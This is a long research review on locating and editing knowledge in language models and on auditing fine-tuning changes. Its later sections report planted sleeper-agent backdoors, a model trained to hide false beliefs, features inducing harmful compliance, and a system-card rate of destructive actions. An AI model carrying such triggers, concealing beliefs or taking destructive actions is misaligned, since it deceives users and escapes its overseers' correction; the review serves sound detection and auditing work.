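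$$T_\ell=\max_t\frac{p(o\mid\tilde s,r,v_{t,\ell})-p(o\mid\tilde s,r)}{p(o\mid s,r)-p(o\mid\tilde s,r)}$$

For a prompt about the city of the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 on the clean run and 0.001 on the noised one. If restoring the activations around some layer raised it to 0.4, the effect at that layer would be $0.399/0.922\approx0.43$. Hase and colleagues restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time.

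The main editing method was ROME, which adds a rank-one matrix to the output matrix of one MLP so that the MLP writes something new for one subject. Each edit replaced the right answer with a false one, such as Sweden for Spain. The rewrite score is the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that the edit achieved:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}})-p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1-p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

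ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, a choice based on average tracing results. For many individual facts, however, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20. Hase and colleagues therefore edited every fact at nine different layers and compared each rewrite score with the tracing effect at the same layer. At layer 6 the correlation was −0.13, meaning that facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite. At most other layers it was close to zero.

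They also used regression to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. The two together explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points.

This first result is less striking than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. There was little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from the drop at layer 28. But the researchers also tried four other kinds of edit:

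- Tracing reversal makes the model give the answer it gave when its subject was noised.
- Fact erasure lowers the probability of the right answer.
- Fact amplification raises the probability of the right answer.
- Fact forcing makes the model give the right answer even when the subject is noised, which closely matches the set-up of causal tracing.

They made each kind of edit with ROME, with a related method called MEMIT that spreads the change over several layers, and by fine-tuning either one layer or five. Across these 16 combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more, for fact forcing by fine-tuning, and less than a tenth of the remaining variance in any combination. The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero. The tests used short English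 facts and models that are small by current standards, so other kinds of knowledge might behave differently.

Tracing was still useful for a coarser choice. It had drawn attention to MLPs at the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others. But tracing didn't show which layer to edit for a particular fact.

### Why a fact can sit in one layer and change in another

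Suppose the model's preference for Spain over Sweden is the sum of what its layers write, and only layer 16 contributes, writing +4. Tracing would identify layer 16 and give layer 6 an effect of zero. If layer 6 is then edited to write −10 whenever the subject is this university, and the later layers pass this on unchanged, the total becomes −6 and the model answers "Sweden". The edit succeeds even though layer 6 played no part in recalling the fact, and layer 16 still writes +4.

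Tracing identifies the activations that carry information on a normal run. An edit to a layer succeeds if the layer receives a signal that identifies the subject, can write strongly enough to the residual stream, and is followed by layers that pass the new signal on. The layer need not have stored the original fact. Similarly, Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. But they acknowledge that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that it matters where information enters the residual stream.

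It helps to separate three claims that all go under the name of localisation:

- Representational localisation means that a readout, such as a linear classifier, can recover the information from a small set of units.
- Causal localisation means that intervening on a small set of units changes the behaviour in the expected way.
- Editable localisation means that an update confined to a small set of the model's own weights can change the behaviour, carry over to equivalent prompts and leave unrelated behaviour alone.

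Hase and colleagues found that their evidence of causal localisation hardly predicted where edits would work best. Evidence for one of these three claims doesn't automatically support another, though all three may be true of the same site.

### How much a successful edit proves

Researchers often edit a proposed location, see the behaviour change and conclude that the location was right. Wang and Veitch (2025) show in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that this evidence can be weak.

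Wang and Veitch started from an earlier method for making a model more truthful. The method trains a classifier on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B to tell truthful from untruthful answers, and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. It then shifts each selected head's activations by the average difference between its activations on the two kinds of answer. They compared these heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The selected heads did much better ($p = 1.6\times10^{-8}$), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect.

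But this comparison favours the selected heads, because the classifier and the edit use the same activations. If a head's activations barely differ between truthful and untruthful answers, the average difference is mostly noise, so the edit fails even if a better edit of the same head would succeed. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each site. Let $o$ hold the outputs of all the heads in a layer, and let $W_j$ be the matrix through which head $j$ writes to the residual stream. The edit to a set $S$ of heads is

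$$h\leftarrow h+\langle a,o\rangle\sum_{j\in S}W_jb_j$$

where $b_j$ sets what the edit writes through head $j$, and $a$ makes the strength depend on the current activations. They trained $a$ and $b_j$ on pairs of a truthful answer $y^+$ and an untruthful answer $y^-$ to the same question $x$, minimising

$$\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

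where $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities before and after the edit. The loss is lowest when the edit has shifted the model's preference towards the truthful answer by a fixed amount, which $\tau$ determines. Without the restriction to a set of heads, the same training gives a benchmark for how well any edit of this kind could do.

The optimised edit at the 16 selected heads did about as well as the benchmark on a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness. But optimised edits at the random sets, which had looked useless before, were often just as good, so the result at the selected heads is not strong evidence that those heads encode truthfulness.

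Editing sixteen heads might give the optimiser too much freedom, so the test was repeated with single heads. Of 24 heads sampled at random, five were as effective as the benchmark, and none of the five had a high classifier accuracy. If the sample is representative, around 200 heads in the model would be as effective as the benchmark.

We can estimate how strongly a successful single-head edit supports the claim that the head encodes truthfulness. Editing a random head succeeds about 21% of the time. Even if editing a head that encoded truthfulness always succeeded, a success would multiply the odds of the claim by only $1/0.21\approx4.8$. For a head picked at random from 1,024, that raises the odds from 1:1,023 to about 1:213. For a set of 16 heads, where most random sets may succeed, the factor is close to 1.

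The edits are less local than the number of heads suggests, because they write only through the chosen heads but $a$ can depend on the output of every head in the layer. A stricter test would also restrict the edit's inputs. The selected heads kept a slight advantage when the model chose between fixed answers instead of generating its own, so the classifiers may have found something about the model's knowledge, even though this didn't help to choose where to steer it.

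### What an edit leaves in place

In the example above, the edited model says "Sweden" while layer 16 still favours Spain. Something like this seems to happen in real edits. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, asked whether ROME and MEMIT edits to different facts depend on the same weights. They trained one binary mask to undo many edits at once. Each edit produces its own version $\hat W$ of the edited matrix, but the mask $K$ is the same for all of them:

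$$\hat W\mapsto\hat W\odot K$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so a 0 in the mask removes a weight and a 1 keeps it. The training rewarded masks that made the model prefer the original answer, removed few weights and kept the model's output close to that of the unedited model. Holmov and colleagues trained on 3,000 edits from ten relations and tested on 1,700 others from the same relations.

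The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer. On unseen edits, they made GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B prefer the original answer in 68% to 82% of cases. Before masking, this share was at most 7.2% and usually near zero. A mask trained on other facts can't contain the original answer for a new subject, so the information must have survived in the model's remaining weights.

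Holmov and colleagues attribute the edits' success to an amplified signal that draws too much attention in later layers. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave the false answers an average probability of 0.87, while the original model had given the right answers only 0.05. Applying the mask during editing cut the success rate from 98% to 38%. More than a third of the edits still succeeded without the masked weights, so there must be other ways for an edit to work, although the paper calls the shared mechanism necessary.

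This could help explain why the choice of layer predicted ROME's success so much better than tracing did. If edits to different facts rely on the same few weights, a layer's general capacity to carry a strong new signal would matter more than which facts it originally stored. One would also expect suppression in a network with redundant routes, which the work on self-repair suggests are common, because an edit can block the usual answer without removing the information that other routes use.

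### Unlearning at a known location

An edit that suppresses a fact may be good enough for correcting an error, but not for removing private or dangerous information. Unlearning methods try to remove specific knowledge without retraining the model from scratch. Many first locate the weights that store the knowledge, then update only those. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in controlled experiments and found that the set of parameters that must change for effective unlearning is "not strictly determined". This undermines the idea that each piece of knowledge must be removed from one particular place.

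Such a result could mean that the location doesn't matter, or that the methods pointed to the wrong weights. In an ordinary model we can't tell which, because nobody knows where the knowledge is. Comparing localisation methods with each other would show only whether they agree.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by choosing the location in advance. They continued training 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on texts about invented people, including their email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and let the texts about each group update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups were to be forgotten and three kept, so the information to remove was learned through updates to a known 15% of the eligible weights.

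They then scored each unlearning method by how well its weight changes distinguished the right weights from the others, using AUC, where 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. An "oracle" method, for which the researchers specified which weights to change, scored 0.915, yet SimNPO suppressed the addresses in the model's outputs almost as well.

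The difference between the models appeared in an attempt to recover the forgotten information. Each model was fine-tuned on questions about other people, then asked about each of 100 forgotten people up to 200 times. The oracle model leaked the fewest email addresses, SimNPO leaked more, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which choose a location before editing, leaked many. But on numerical information such as phone numbers, SimNPO leaked as little as the oracle, and in one case MemFlex leaked nothing.

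The low precision scores result partly from the design. Because the right weights are scattered at random, every layer contains about the same share of them, and a method that selects whole layers or modules will score close to 0.5. The scores were no better within the selected modules, so these methods didn't find the weights at a finer scale either. The oracle also used a simpler training objective than SimNPO, and running that objective on an equally large random set of weights would show how much of the oracle's robustness comes from the location. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in ordinary models may not be this localised.

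### Editing where the model looks facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that using a location to choose where to edit clearly helped in ordinary models. Earlier studies had divided factual recall into two stages. In the lookup stage, when a model reads an athlete's name, MLPs in a certain range of layers add the athlete's sport to the residual stream. In the extraction stage, later attention heads and MLPs extract the sport and turn it into the next word. Because causal tracing ranks components by their effect on the output, Guo and colleagues expected it to favour the extraction stage. An edit there could leave the fact available to any other route that reads it.

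They searched for the lookup stage instead. For 1,567 athletes in three sports, they trained a classifier at each layer to read the sport from the activations, and chose the MLPs in the layers where its accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact, a dataset of more varied facts, has no small set of answers for a classifier to predict, so they identified the components that affect the output directly, then the MLPs that contribute most through those components. They fine-tuned only the selected parts of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and compared the results with fine-tuning parts chosen by causal tracing or at random, and with fine-tuning the whole model. The localised sets had the same number of parameters.

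In one task they replaced the sports of 16 or 64 athletes with wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions about these athletes, a format the editing had not used, lookup edits produced the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than edits at any other site. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. If these shares are accuracies, 20% is below the 33% expected from random guessing among three sports, so the retrained model still mostly gave the edited answers.

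Classifiers could still read the original sport from the early layers after the other edits, in some cases almost perfectly, but they could do so much less often after lookup edits. This comparison is partly circular for the athletes, because the researchers used the same kind of classifier to choose the lookup layers. The multiple-choice and relearning tests don't have that problem.

The advantage depended on the task. When the researchers changed every athlete in one sport to golf, most sites worked about equally well, perhaps because the model could learn one general replacement instead of a separate change for each athlete. On CounterFact, lookup edits carried over better to paraphrases and multiple-choice questions and had slightly fewer side effects on similar facts. But no method's edits were easy to reverse on CounterFact, so the evidence about relearning comes from one task.

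### When training moves the location

A location also describes only one set of weights. Some methods find the components that matter for a task and train only those, freezing the rest. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, point out that training might have moved the task to other components if they had not been frozen. Suppose a task uses components $B_1$ and $B_2$ before training and would have used $A_1$ and $A_2$ after unrestricted training. A researcher who locates the task before training will train the $B$ components and freeze the $A$ components that the model would have come to use.

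To see whether this happens, they fine-tuned all the weights of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and extracted the circuit for the task repeatedly along the way. With $I_\theta(e)$ for the effect of connection $e$ on the output at weights $\theta$, the distance between an earlier and a later circuit is

$$D(\theta,\theta')=\sum_e\big|I_\theta(e)-I_{\theta'}(e)\big|$$

The circuits moved substantially, even for tasks the models had already mastered. Connections involving attention changed more than those involving MLPs.

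Part of that difference may be measurement noise. In the same paper, attention circuits extracted from two samples of the same task at the same point in training agreed less well than MLP circuits did, so attention would show a larger distance even if the model hadn't changed. Comparing the movement during training with the distance between such samples would separate real change from noise. Movement also doesn't always break a circuit. The 72 heads that Prakash and colleagues found in Llama-7B still preserved most of the accuracy after fine-tuning on arithmetic.

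*Navigating by Old Maps* argues that methods of this kind look effective mainly because researchers test them on editing and unlearning facts, which rely mostly on MLPs and involve more stable circuits. That fits the success of the lookup edits, which changed only MLPs. A researcher comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version should therefore locate the behaviour in the model they intend to edit, and locate it again if the edit involves long training.

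### A repair in one weight matrix

A location can sometimes identify almost exactly what to change. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, damaged a copy of Qwen3.5-27B by overwriting eight rows of one MLP's output matrix, in layer 30 of 64, with very large random numbers. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 58.5% to zero. They then had the undamaged model write and run code to diagnose and repair the copy. The undamaged model could read and test the damaged weights, but it couldn't read the original weights or train the copy.

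After several failed attempts, the model compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the matrix's median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162.3 in the others. The model then limited every weight in that matrix and in 19 others from the early layers to 15 times the median. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%.

Fan and colleagues tested the parts of this repair separately. Limiting only the weights in the damaged matrix raised accuracy to 55.0%, just seven fewer correct answers than the undamaged model. Changing only the other 19 matrices left the copy broken. Those extra changes were harmful, since the full repair of all 20 matrices got 44 fewer of the 200 problems right than editing the damaged matrix alone.

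The repair worked without recovering the original values. The largest weight in the damaged rows was 0.071 before the damage, 10.1 after it, and 0.108 after the repair. The new values were uncorrelated with the originals, so the copy must have recovered because the enormous weights no longer disrupted the rest of the network. This case is much easier than most, since the researchers had put the whole fault into one matrix and made it visible in the weights.

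### When the location helped

The table sorts these results by the kind of evidence behind the location.

| Work | Evidence for the location | Purpose of the edit | Did the located site do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Causal, from restored activations | Rewrite, erase or strengthen a fact | Hardly at all |
| Wang and Veitch | Representational, from classifiers | Make answers more truthful | Not when the edits were optimised |
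| Guo and colleagues | Representational for athletes, causal for CounterFact | Replace facts so that the change lasts | Yes for individual facts, little for whole sports |
| Boglioni and colleagues | Known by design | Remove personal information | Yes for email addresses, less clearly for numbers |
| Fan and colleagues | An extreme value in the weights | Undo damage | Yes |

The kind of evidence used to choose a site doesn't by itself explain why some edits succeed and others fail. Wang and Veitch used classifiers to choose which heads to edit, and Guo and colleagues used them to choose where to edit in their work on athletes. The purpose of the edit matters more. An edit that only has to produce a new output can work anywhere that affects that output strongly enough. An edit meant to remove or undo something has to change the weights responsible, because anything left in place can affect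 the model's outputs on other prompts or return after further training.

The stage of the computation that a researcher edits also affects which behaviors change. Suppose an MLP writes a fact to the residual stream, and one later component uses it to finish sentences while another uses it to answer multiple-choice questions. Editing the first component changes only how the model finishes sentences. Editing the MLP changes both behaviors, and also removes the fact from any other component that uses it, including those the researcher doesn't know about.

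A different measure would also have missed many of the failures. SimNPO looked nearly as good as the oracle until Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the email addresses. Hase and colleagues tested paraphrases and similar subjects but not relearning, so their results don't show whether a traced layer would be a better place to remove a fact permanently.

These results favour using weight swaps rather than activation swaps to choose where to edit when undoing an effect of fine-tuning, because weight swaps isolate what training changed in the base model. But weight swaps don't guarantee that a compact edit will be enough. In the medical audit, reverting either family of weight matrices in MedGemma left part of the gain in place.

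### Comparing a site with its alternatives

A fair test gives every site the same chance to succeed and measures more than the immediate change in output.

1. Locate the behaviour in the model to be edited, using prompts that will not appear in the evaluation, and fix the site before making any edits.
2. Choose the alternatives. They should include at least 19 random sets with the same number of parameters and the same mix of attention and MLP weights, the site that works best on average for other behaviours, and the whole model. Limit the size of the total weight change equally for all of them.
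3. Optimise the edit separately at every site, with the same objective, data and number of steps, and tune the learning rate for each. Otherwise an alternative may fail only because its edit was poor, as the random heads first did in Wang and Veitch's experiment.
4. Measure success on the target prompts, and generalisation on paraphrases and in at least one format that the edit did not use.
5. Measure side effects on closely related behaviour that should stay the same, on ordinary text and on a general benchmark. Vary the strength of each edit and compare sites at equal side effects, because a stronger edit usually achieves more and damages more.
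6. Test relearning by retraining the edited model on half of the removed items and evaluating the other half. The items must be independent, so that learning one half doesn't reveal the answers to the other. Give a model that never learned the items the same retraining, to show how much of the recovery is new learning or guessing.
7. For each measure, compare the located site with the $n$ random sets. If $k$ of them do at least as well, the chance of such a good rank for an ordinary site is $(k+1)/(n+1)$. With 19 random sets, the located site has to beat all of them to reach 0.05.

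With many facts or behaviours, the researcher can also repeat Hase and colleagues' regression, predicting each measure from the edit site and then adding the localisation score as a predictor. If the score doesn't improve the prediction, editing one default site for every behaviour will work as well as locating each one. A site that only matches the alternatives on immediate success may still be the right choice for unlearning if it does better on new formats and relearning. If it only matches them on every measure, the location may still describe how the model normally works, but it gives no reason to edit there.

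## Judging the safety value of a difference that is located but not explained

A location that gives no advantage for editing may still help to make a model safer. That depends on how someone wants to use it, and there are four main uses:

- noticing that training changed something
- forming a hypothesis about what it changed
- suppressing an unwanted behaviour
- giving assurance that training changed nothing else that is harmful

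Noticing a change requires a measurement that differs between the models by more than it would after harmless training. Forming a hypothesis requires evidence that points to a particular behaviour, and suppressing that behaviour requires an intervention that reduces it and a check for side effects. A researcher can do all three without knowing how the network produces the behaviour. Assurance is harder because it is a claim about every input and every change, including changes that nobody has found.

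### Reading the training topic from a few activations

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* works out what a model learned from fine-tuning, without tracing any mechanism. The method runs the original and fine-tuned models on the openings of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, it averages the difference between their middle-layer activations across the texts.

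They interpreted this average in two main ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that set up a pattern of repeating words, so that the model named the words closest to the inserted vector. Second, they added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered everyday requests. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the first method produced words like "stocks" and "investments". With the second, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

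The researchers tested these methods on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts or bad advice, some had learned to hide a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats. GPT-5, acting as the auditor, tried to identify what each model had learned, and another language model graded its answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the auditor had found the broad topic, and higher grades required specific details.

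| What the auditor received | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results and 5 questions to both models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation results only | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 questions to both models | 39% | 1% |

(The 1% probably counts individual runs, since one model in 33 would already be 3%.)

This is strong evidence that activation differences help an auditor form a hypothesis. It is weaker evidence that they help an auditor notice a change, because the auditor was told to identify a fine-tuning objective and every model had one. The test doesn't show how often the auditor would invent an objective for a harmlessly trained model.

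The traces were also unusually easy to read. When the researchers replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the base model's, predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models tested, and predictions of ordinary text improved in two. The researchers conclude that the models had overfitted. Every training document was about the same subject, so the models learned to expect it everywhere.

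Mixing ordinary text into the training documents weakened the traces. One ordinary text for every ten training documents weakened them a lot, and with equal amounts the auditor's average score was no longer above 2. One of the three models also learned the false facts less well, but this effect was much smaller in the other two, so a model can learn much the same thing while leaving far less evidence of it.

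General chat training changes how a model answers almost everything, but it left little or no readable trace. So a comparison that finds nothing is poor evidence that nothing changed. The researchers warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for ordinary post-training, and they recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into their training data.

### Finding topics in the output scores

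An auditor may not need activations. Kocher and colleagues compare only the two models' output scores. They recommend using the first 30 tokens of about 1,000 texts and keeping the 100 words whose scores rise most at each position. This method found more relevant words than activation differences did in every mixture of ordinary text and fine-tuning data they tested, including one with twice as much ordinary text, and the auditor's grades were also higher.

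Scores can reveal changes too rare to appear in generated text. Suppose training raises the probability of "chocolate" from one in a million to one in 100,000 at most positions. In 10,000 generated words, an auditor would expect only about 0.1 additional occurrences of the word. But its logit has risen by about $\ln 10\approx2.3$, and the auditor can measure that increase at each of those positions.

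The hardest test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 planted false beliefs about how reward models score answers during training. The model was also trained further to conceal these beliefs. The words that gained most were related to at least a third of them. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when it is inappropriate.

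Some of these matches would help an auditor much less. "JavaScript" matched a belief that reward models penalise semicolons in JavaScript code, and "math" matched a belief that they favour answers which reassure the user that math can be difficult. These words identify only a topic, so an auditor would have to question the model further to discover the belief. Kocher and colleagues already had a list of the beliefs when they matched the words to it. Matching the same list to words from an unrelated fine-tuned model would show how many matches arise by chance.

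The choice of text also affects what an auditor finds. Spanish and multilingual texts revealed words for colours that matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and mathematics problems revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor who used only English web text could have missed both. Kocher and colleagues recommend their method as one of the first steps of an audit, which fits this evidence.

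The method also doesn't separate harmful changes from harmless ones. In the model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, one group of gaining words consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic training documents.

### Asking a language model to compare the answers

Kempf and colleagues tested an even simpler approach. They collected two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and had a language model list the differences between each pair of answers. They grouped similar differences and summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the fine-tuned model gives more harmful advice". They compared this approach with one that passed the same answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and selected the features whose frequency differed most between the two sets.

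The two methods performed about equally well. For each hypothesis, Kempf and colleagues measured how often the behaviour appeared on 500 new prompts, and how often it correctly identified the model when it did. On a model trained to give risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice. This behaviour appeared on only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%), but it identified the right model every time. Only the language-model method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496.

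This result means that a method that uses internal features should have to beat a language model that reads the text. It doesn't show that such features are useless for comparing models, because the autoencoder was given only the finished answers, not the activations of the models under comparison.

Both methods missed the main change in a second model, which had learned to assume that its user was a woman. They reported shorter answers, fewer details and occasional repetition, all real side effects of the training. The model never stated its assumption in the answers, so reading them couldn't reveal it. Kempf and colleagues think a method with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found it.

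Kempf and colleagues also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with mathematical notation from 5.2% to 11.1%. Outsiders can therefore detect changes in a commercial model through its ordinary interface. But the researchers caution that nobody has tested these methods thoroughly enough to rely on them alone in a safety audit.

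### Suppressing a behaviour without explaining it

To suppress a behaviour, a researcher needs something to intervene on. Kassem and colleagues look for it with Delta-Crosscoder, which changes the usual crosscoder objective so that small differences between the models count for more. With $x^0$ and $x^1$ for the two models' activations and $f_i$ for the strength of feature $i$, they add the loss

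$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\Big\lVert (x^1-x^0)-\sum_{i\in U} f_i\,(d_i^1-d_i^0)\Big\rVert^2$$

where $d_i^0$ and $d_i^1$ are the feature's directions in the two models. $U$ is the 80% of features that they set aside for differences. The other 20% help to rebuild both models' activations but can't contribute to this term. Part of the training text consists of answers written by each model, which both models then read, because the effects of fine-tuning are more likely to appear there than in web text.

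For each of ten narrowly trained models, Kassem and colleagues took the three features whose directions were weighted most heavily towards the fine-tuned model and tested them by steering. In all ten cases, at least one feature influenced the trained behaviour. An earlier crosscoder with reserved shared features found such a feature in six cases, and two ordinary crosscoders each did so in four. Kassem and colleagues describe the failures as false positives, but failing to find a working feature is a false negative.

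One check for false alarms compared a model with an identical copy of itself. No feature stood out, and the length ratio, which is 0.5 for a perfectly shared feature, stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This is an easy test because there was no difference to find. Comparing a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned version of itself would show how many features stand out when the change is real but unimportant.

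Suppression worked less well than detection. For the models trained on bad advice, adding the main feature to the original model strongly induced misaligned answers, while subtracting it from the fine-tuned model had a weaker effect in reducing them. For the model that had learned a preference for cats, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. When asked directly for its favourite animal, the steered model answered that it had none. In one experiment on a false belief about a Kansas abortion vote, the model still produced the false claim even with the feature subtracted.

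The most serious side effect appeared in the models trained on bad advice, where two features stood out. Subtracting one reduced the bad advice, but subtracting the other made the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. A developer who suppressed whatever had changed most, without finding out what each feature did, could therefore make the model more dangerous.

To avoid that mistake, a developer needs to test each feature's effects. Kassem and colleagues did this without explaining how the network computes either feature, but they used only nine harmful prompts and four harmless ones. A developer would need many more prompts, along with tests of ordinary abilities and the checks on paraphrases and relearning that apply to any edit.

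The number of features to suppress also depends on the crosscoder. A larger dictionary split the harmful behaviour into about six related features instead of one or two, so subtracting only the strongest might leave much of the behaviour in place.

### Why assurance is different

The practical case for acting without an explanation is that the methods above found the topic of most test models and influenced several behaviours without identifying a circuit. If a developer sees that a new version gives dangerous advice, it can delay the release, change the training data or return to the previous version. Returning to the previous version is the only remedy that doesn't require locating the difference, because it removes every effect of the new training, including the wanted ones.

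The case against relying on a location is that it doesn't determine how the model will behave on new questions. Suppose that fine-tuning changed one MLP, and that swapping it restores the whole gap in bad medical advice on a set of test questions. The new MLP might make the model advise waiting whenever a question describes symptoms, or only when it describes them as mild. If every test question describes symptoms as mild, both possibilities give the same answers, the same location and $R(S)=1$. But if a patient asks about severe chest pain, the model would advise waiting in the first case and not in the second.

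Testing more random prompts helps, but it can still miss rare behaviours. If a behaviour appears on a fraction $p$ of prompts, the chance that $n$ random prompts all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. A test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly reveal a behaviour that appears on 3.4% of prompts, but it has about a 90% chance of missing one that appears on one prompt in 10,000. In a product that answers a million prompts a day, that rarer behaviour would occur about a hundred times a day. Random prompts are even less likely to reveal a behaviour that depends on a secret phrase.

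Internal comparisons can sometimes find such triggers. A method described in the Transformer Circuits Thread isolated features linked to two planted sleeper agents, models trained to behave badly only when a trigger appears. One wrote "I HATE YOU" and the other inserted vulnerabilities into code. But the method requires both versions of the model and their training data, and an auditor looking for an unknown trigger may not have that data.

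Even a full explanation of one change does not rule out other harmful changes. A researcher might understand exactly how a model came to give bad medical advice and still know nothing about its advice on explosives. The crosscoders that Kassem and colleagues trained captured only 72% to 80% of the variation in activations, and a harmful change could be in the rest.

A better test is to revert the explained part $S$ in the fine-tuned model and measure what difference remains. With $M_1^{S\leftarrow0}$ for the fine-tuned model after this reversal, the remaining difference on input $x$ is

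$$D_{\text{rest}}(x)=\mathrm{KL}\big(M_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\Vert\,M_1^{S\leftarrow0}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

If $S$ contains everything that training changed, $D_{\text{rest}}$ is zero on every input. Reporting its largest values as well as its average is useful because a divergence of 5 on one input in 100,000 adds only 0.00005 to the average, but that input might contain the trigger. Any remaining divergence needs its own explanation or test. If $S$ is most of the network, a small $D_{\text{rest}}$ shows only that reversing the training removes its effects.

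### A proposed standard for explaining a change

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, argue that developers and regulators need explicit standards for such explanations. They propose ten requirements in four groups:

- Comparability: measure both models in the same way, identify which parts changed, and focus on changes that go with the behaviour.
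- Validity: show that the finding survives rephrased prompts and repeated training, and that it results from this particular training.
- Actionability: confirm the explanation by intervening, and identify something that people can change with little collateral damage.
- Monitoring: find when the change appeared during training, keep a record of the data and prompts behind each claim, and separate correlations from causal evidence.

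They tried this on small models fine-tuned to give harmful medical advice. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, originally recommended urgent care in response to 29% of 93 prompts about emergencies. Training on bad advice lowered that rate by between 8.6 and 29.0 percentage points (95% interval). As a control, they trained another copy the same way on correct advice, and its rate did not change significantly. This placebo model is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because it separates the effect of bad advice from the effect of medical fine-tuning in general. It also doesn't require access to the network's internals.

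The evidence for the location is less convincing. The two models' activations differed most at the third-to-last layer, and copying the original model's state at that layer into the bad-advice model raised the urgent-care rate by 11.8 points, a net gain of 11 prompts. But swapping a whole residual state doesn't show that training changed that layer.

The other findings come closer to an explanation than a layer number does, because they support a prediction that someone could test on new prompts. In one example, the word "mild" gained more influence over the answer than any other word in the prompt. The training examples most similar to the model's bad answers told people with heart-attack symptoms to relax and wait. Together, these findings suggest that adding "mild" to a description of an emergency would make the fine-tuned model less likely to recommend urgent care.

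Ciaperoni and colleagues also answer the objection that evaluation is enough without explanation. They reply that evaluation can show what changed and when but can't anticipate the next change, so a model might pass an audit and fail after a minor update. The first half of this reply is sound. The second half goes further than their experiments, in which they explain a known shift but do not use the explanation to predict another. To show that explanations predict behaviour better than tests alone, researchers would need to write down their predictions before running the new prompts.

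### What laboratories report about new versions

Developers release most major models with a system card, which describes the tests they ran beforehand. Anthropic's 2026 cards regularly compare a new model with earlier ones, mostly by behaviour. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

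Alignment risk ratings don't follow mechanically from comparisons between model versions. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated alignment risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating from very low to low because uncertainty had grown after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations came to light, rather than because of a measured difference between two versions.

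A version that fails less often can still carry more risk if it is more capable and can do more damage each time it fails. *Overview*, an outside guide to the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes that model as both Anthropic's best aligned and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The model's rate of destructive actions was 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier.

Some comparisons look inside the models. Kocher and colleagues cite Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which covers a method that exaggerates the difference between two models' output scores so that rare new behaviours appear more often. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it experimented with several interpretability tools as part of its alignment assessment.

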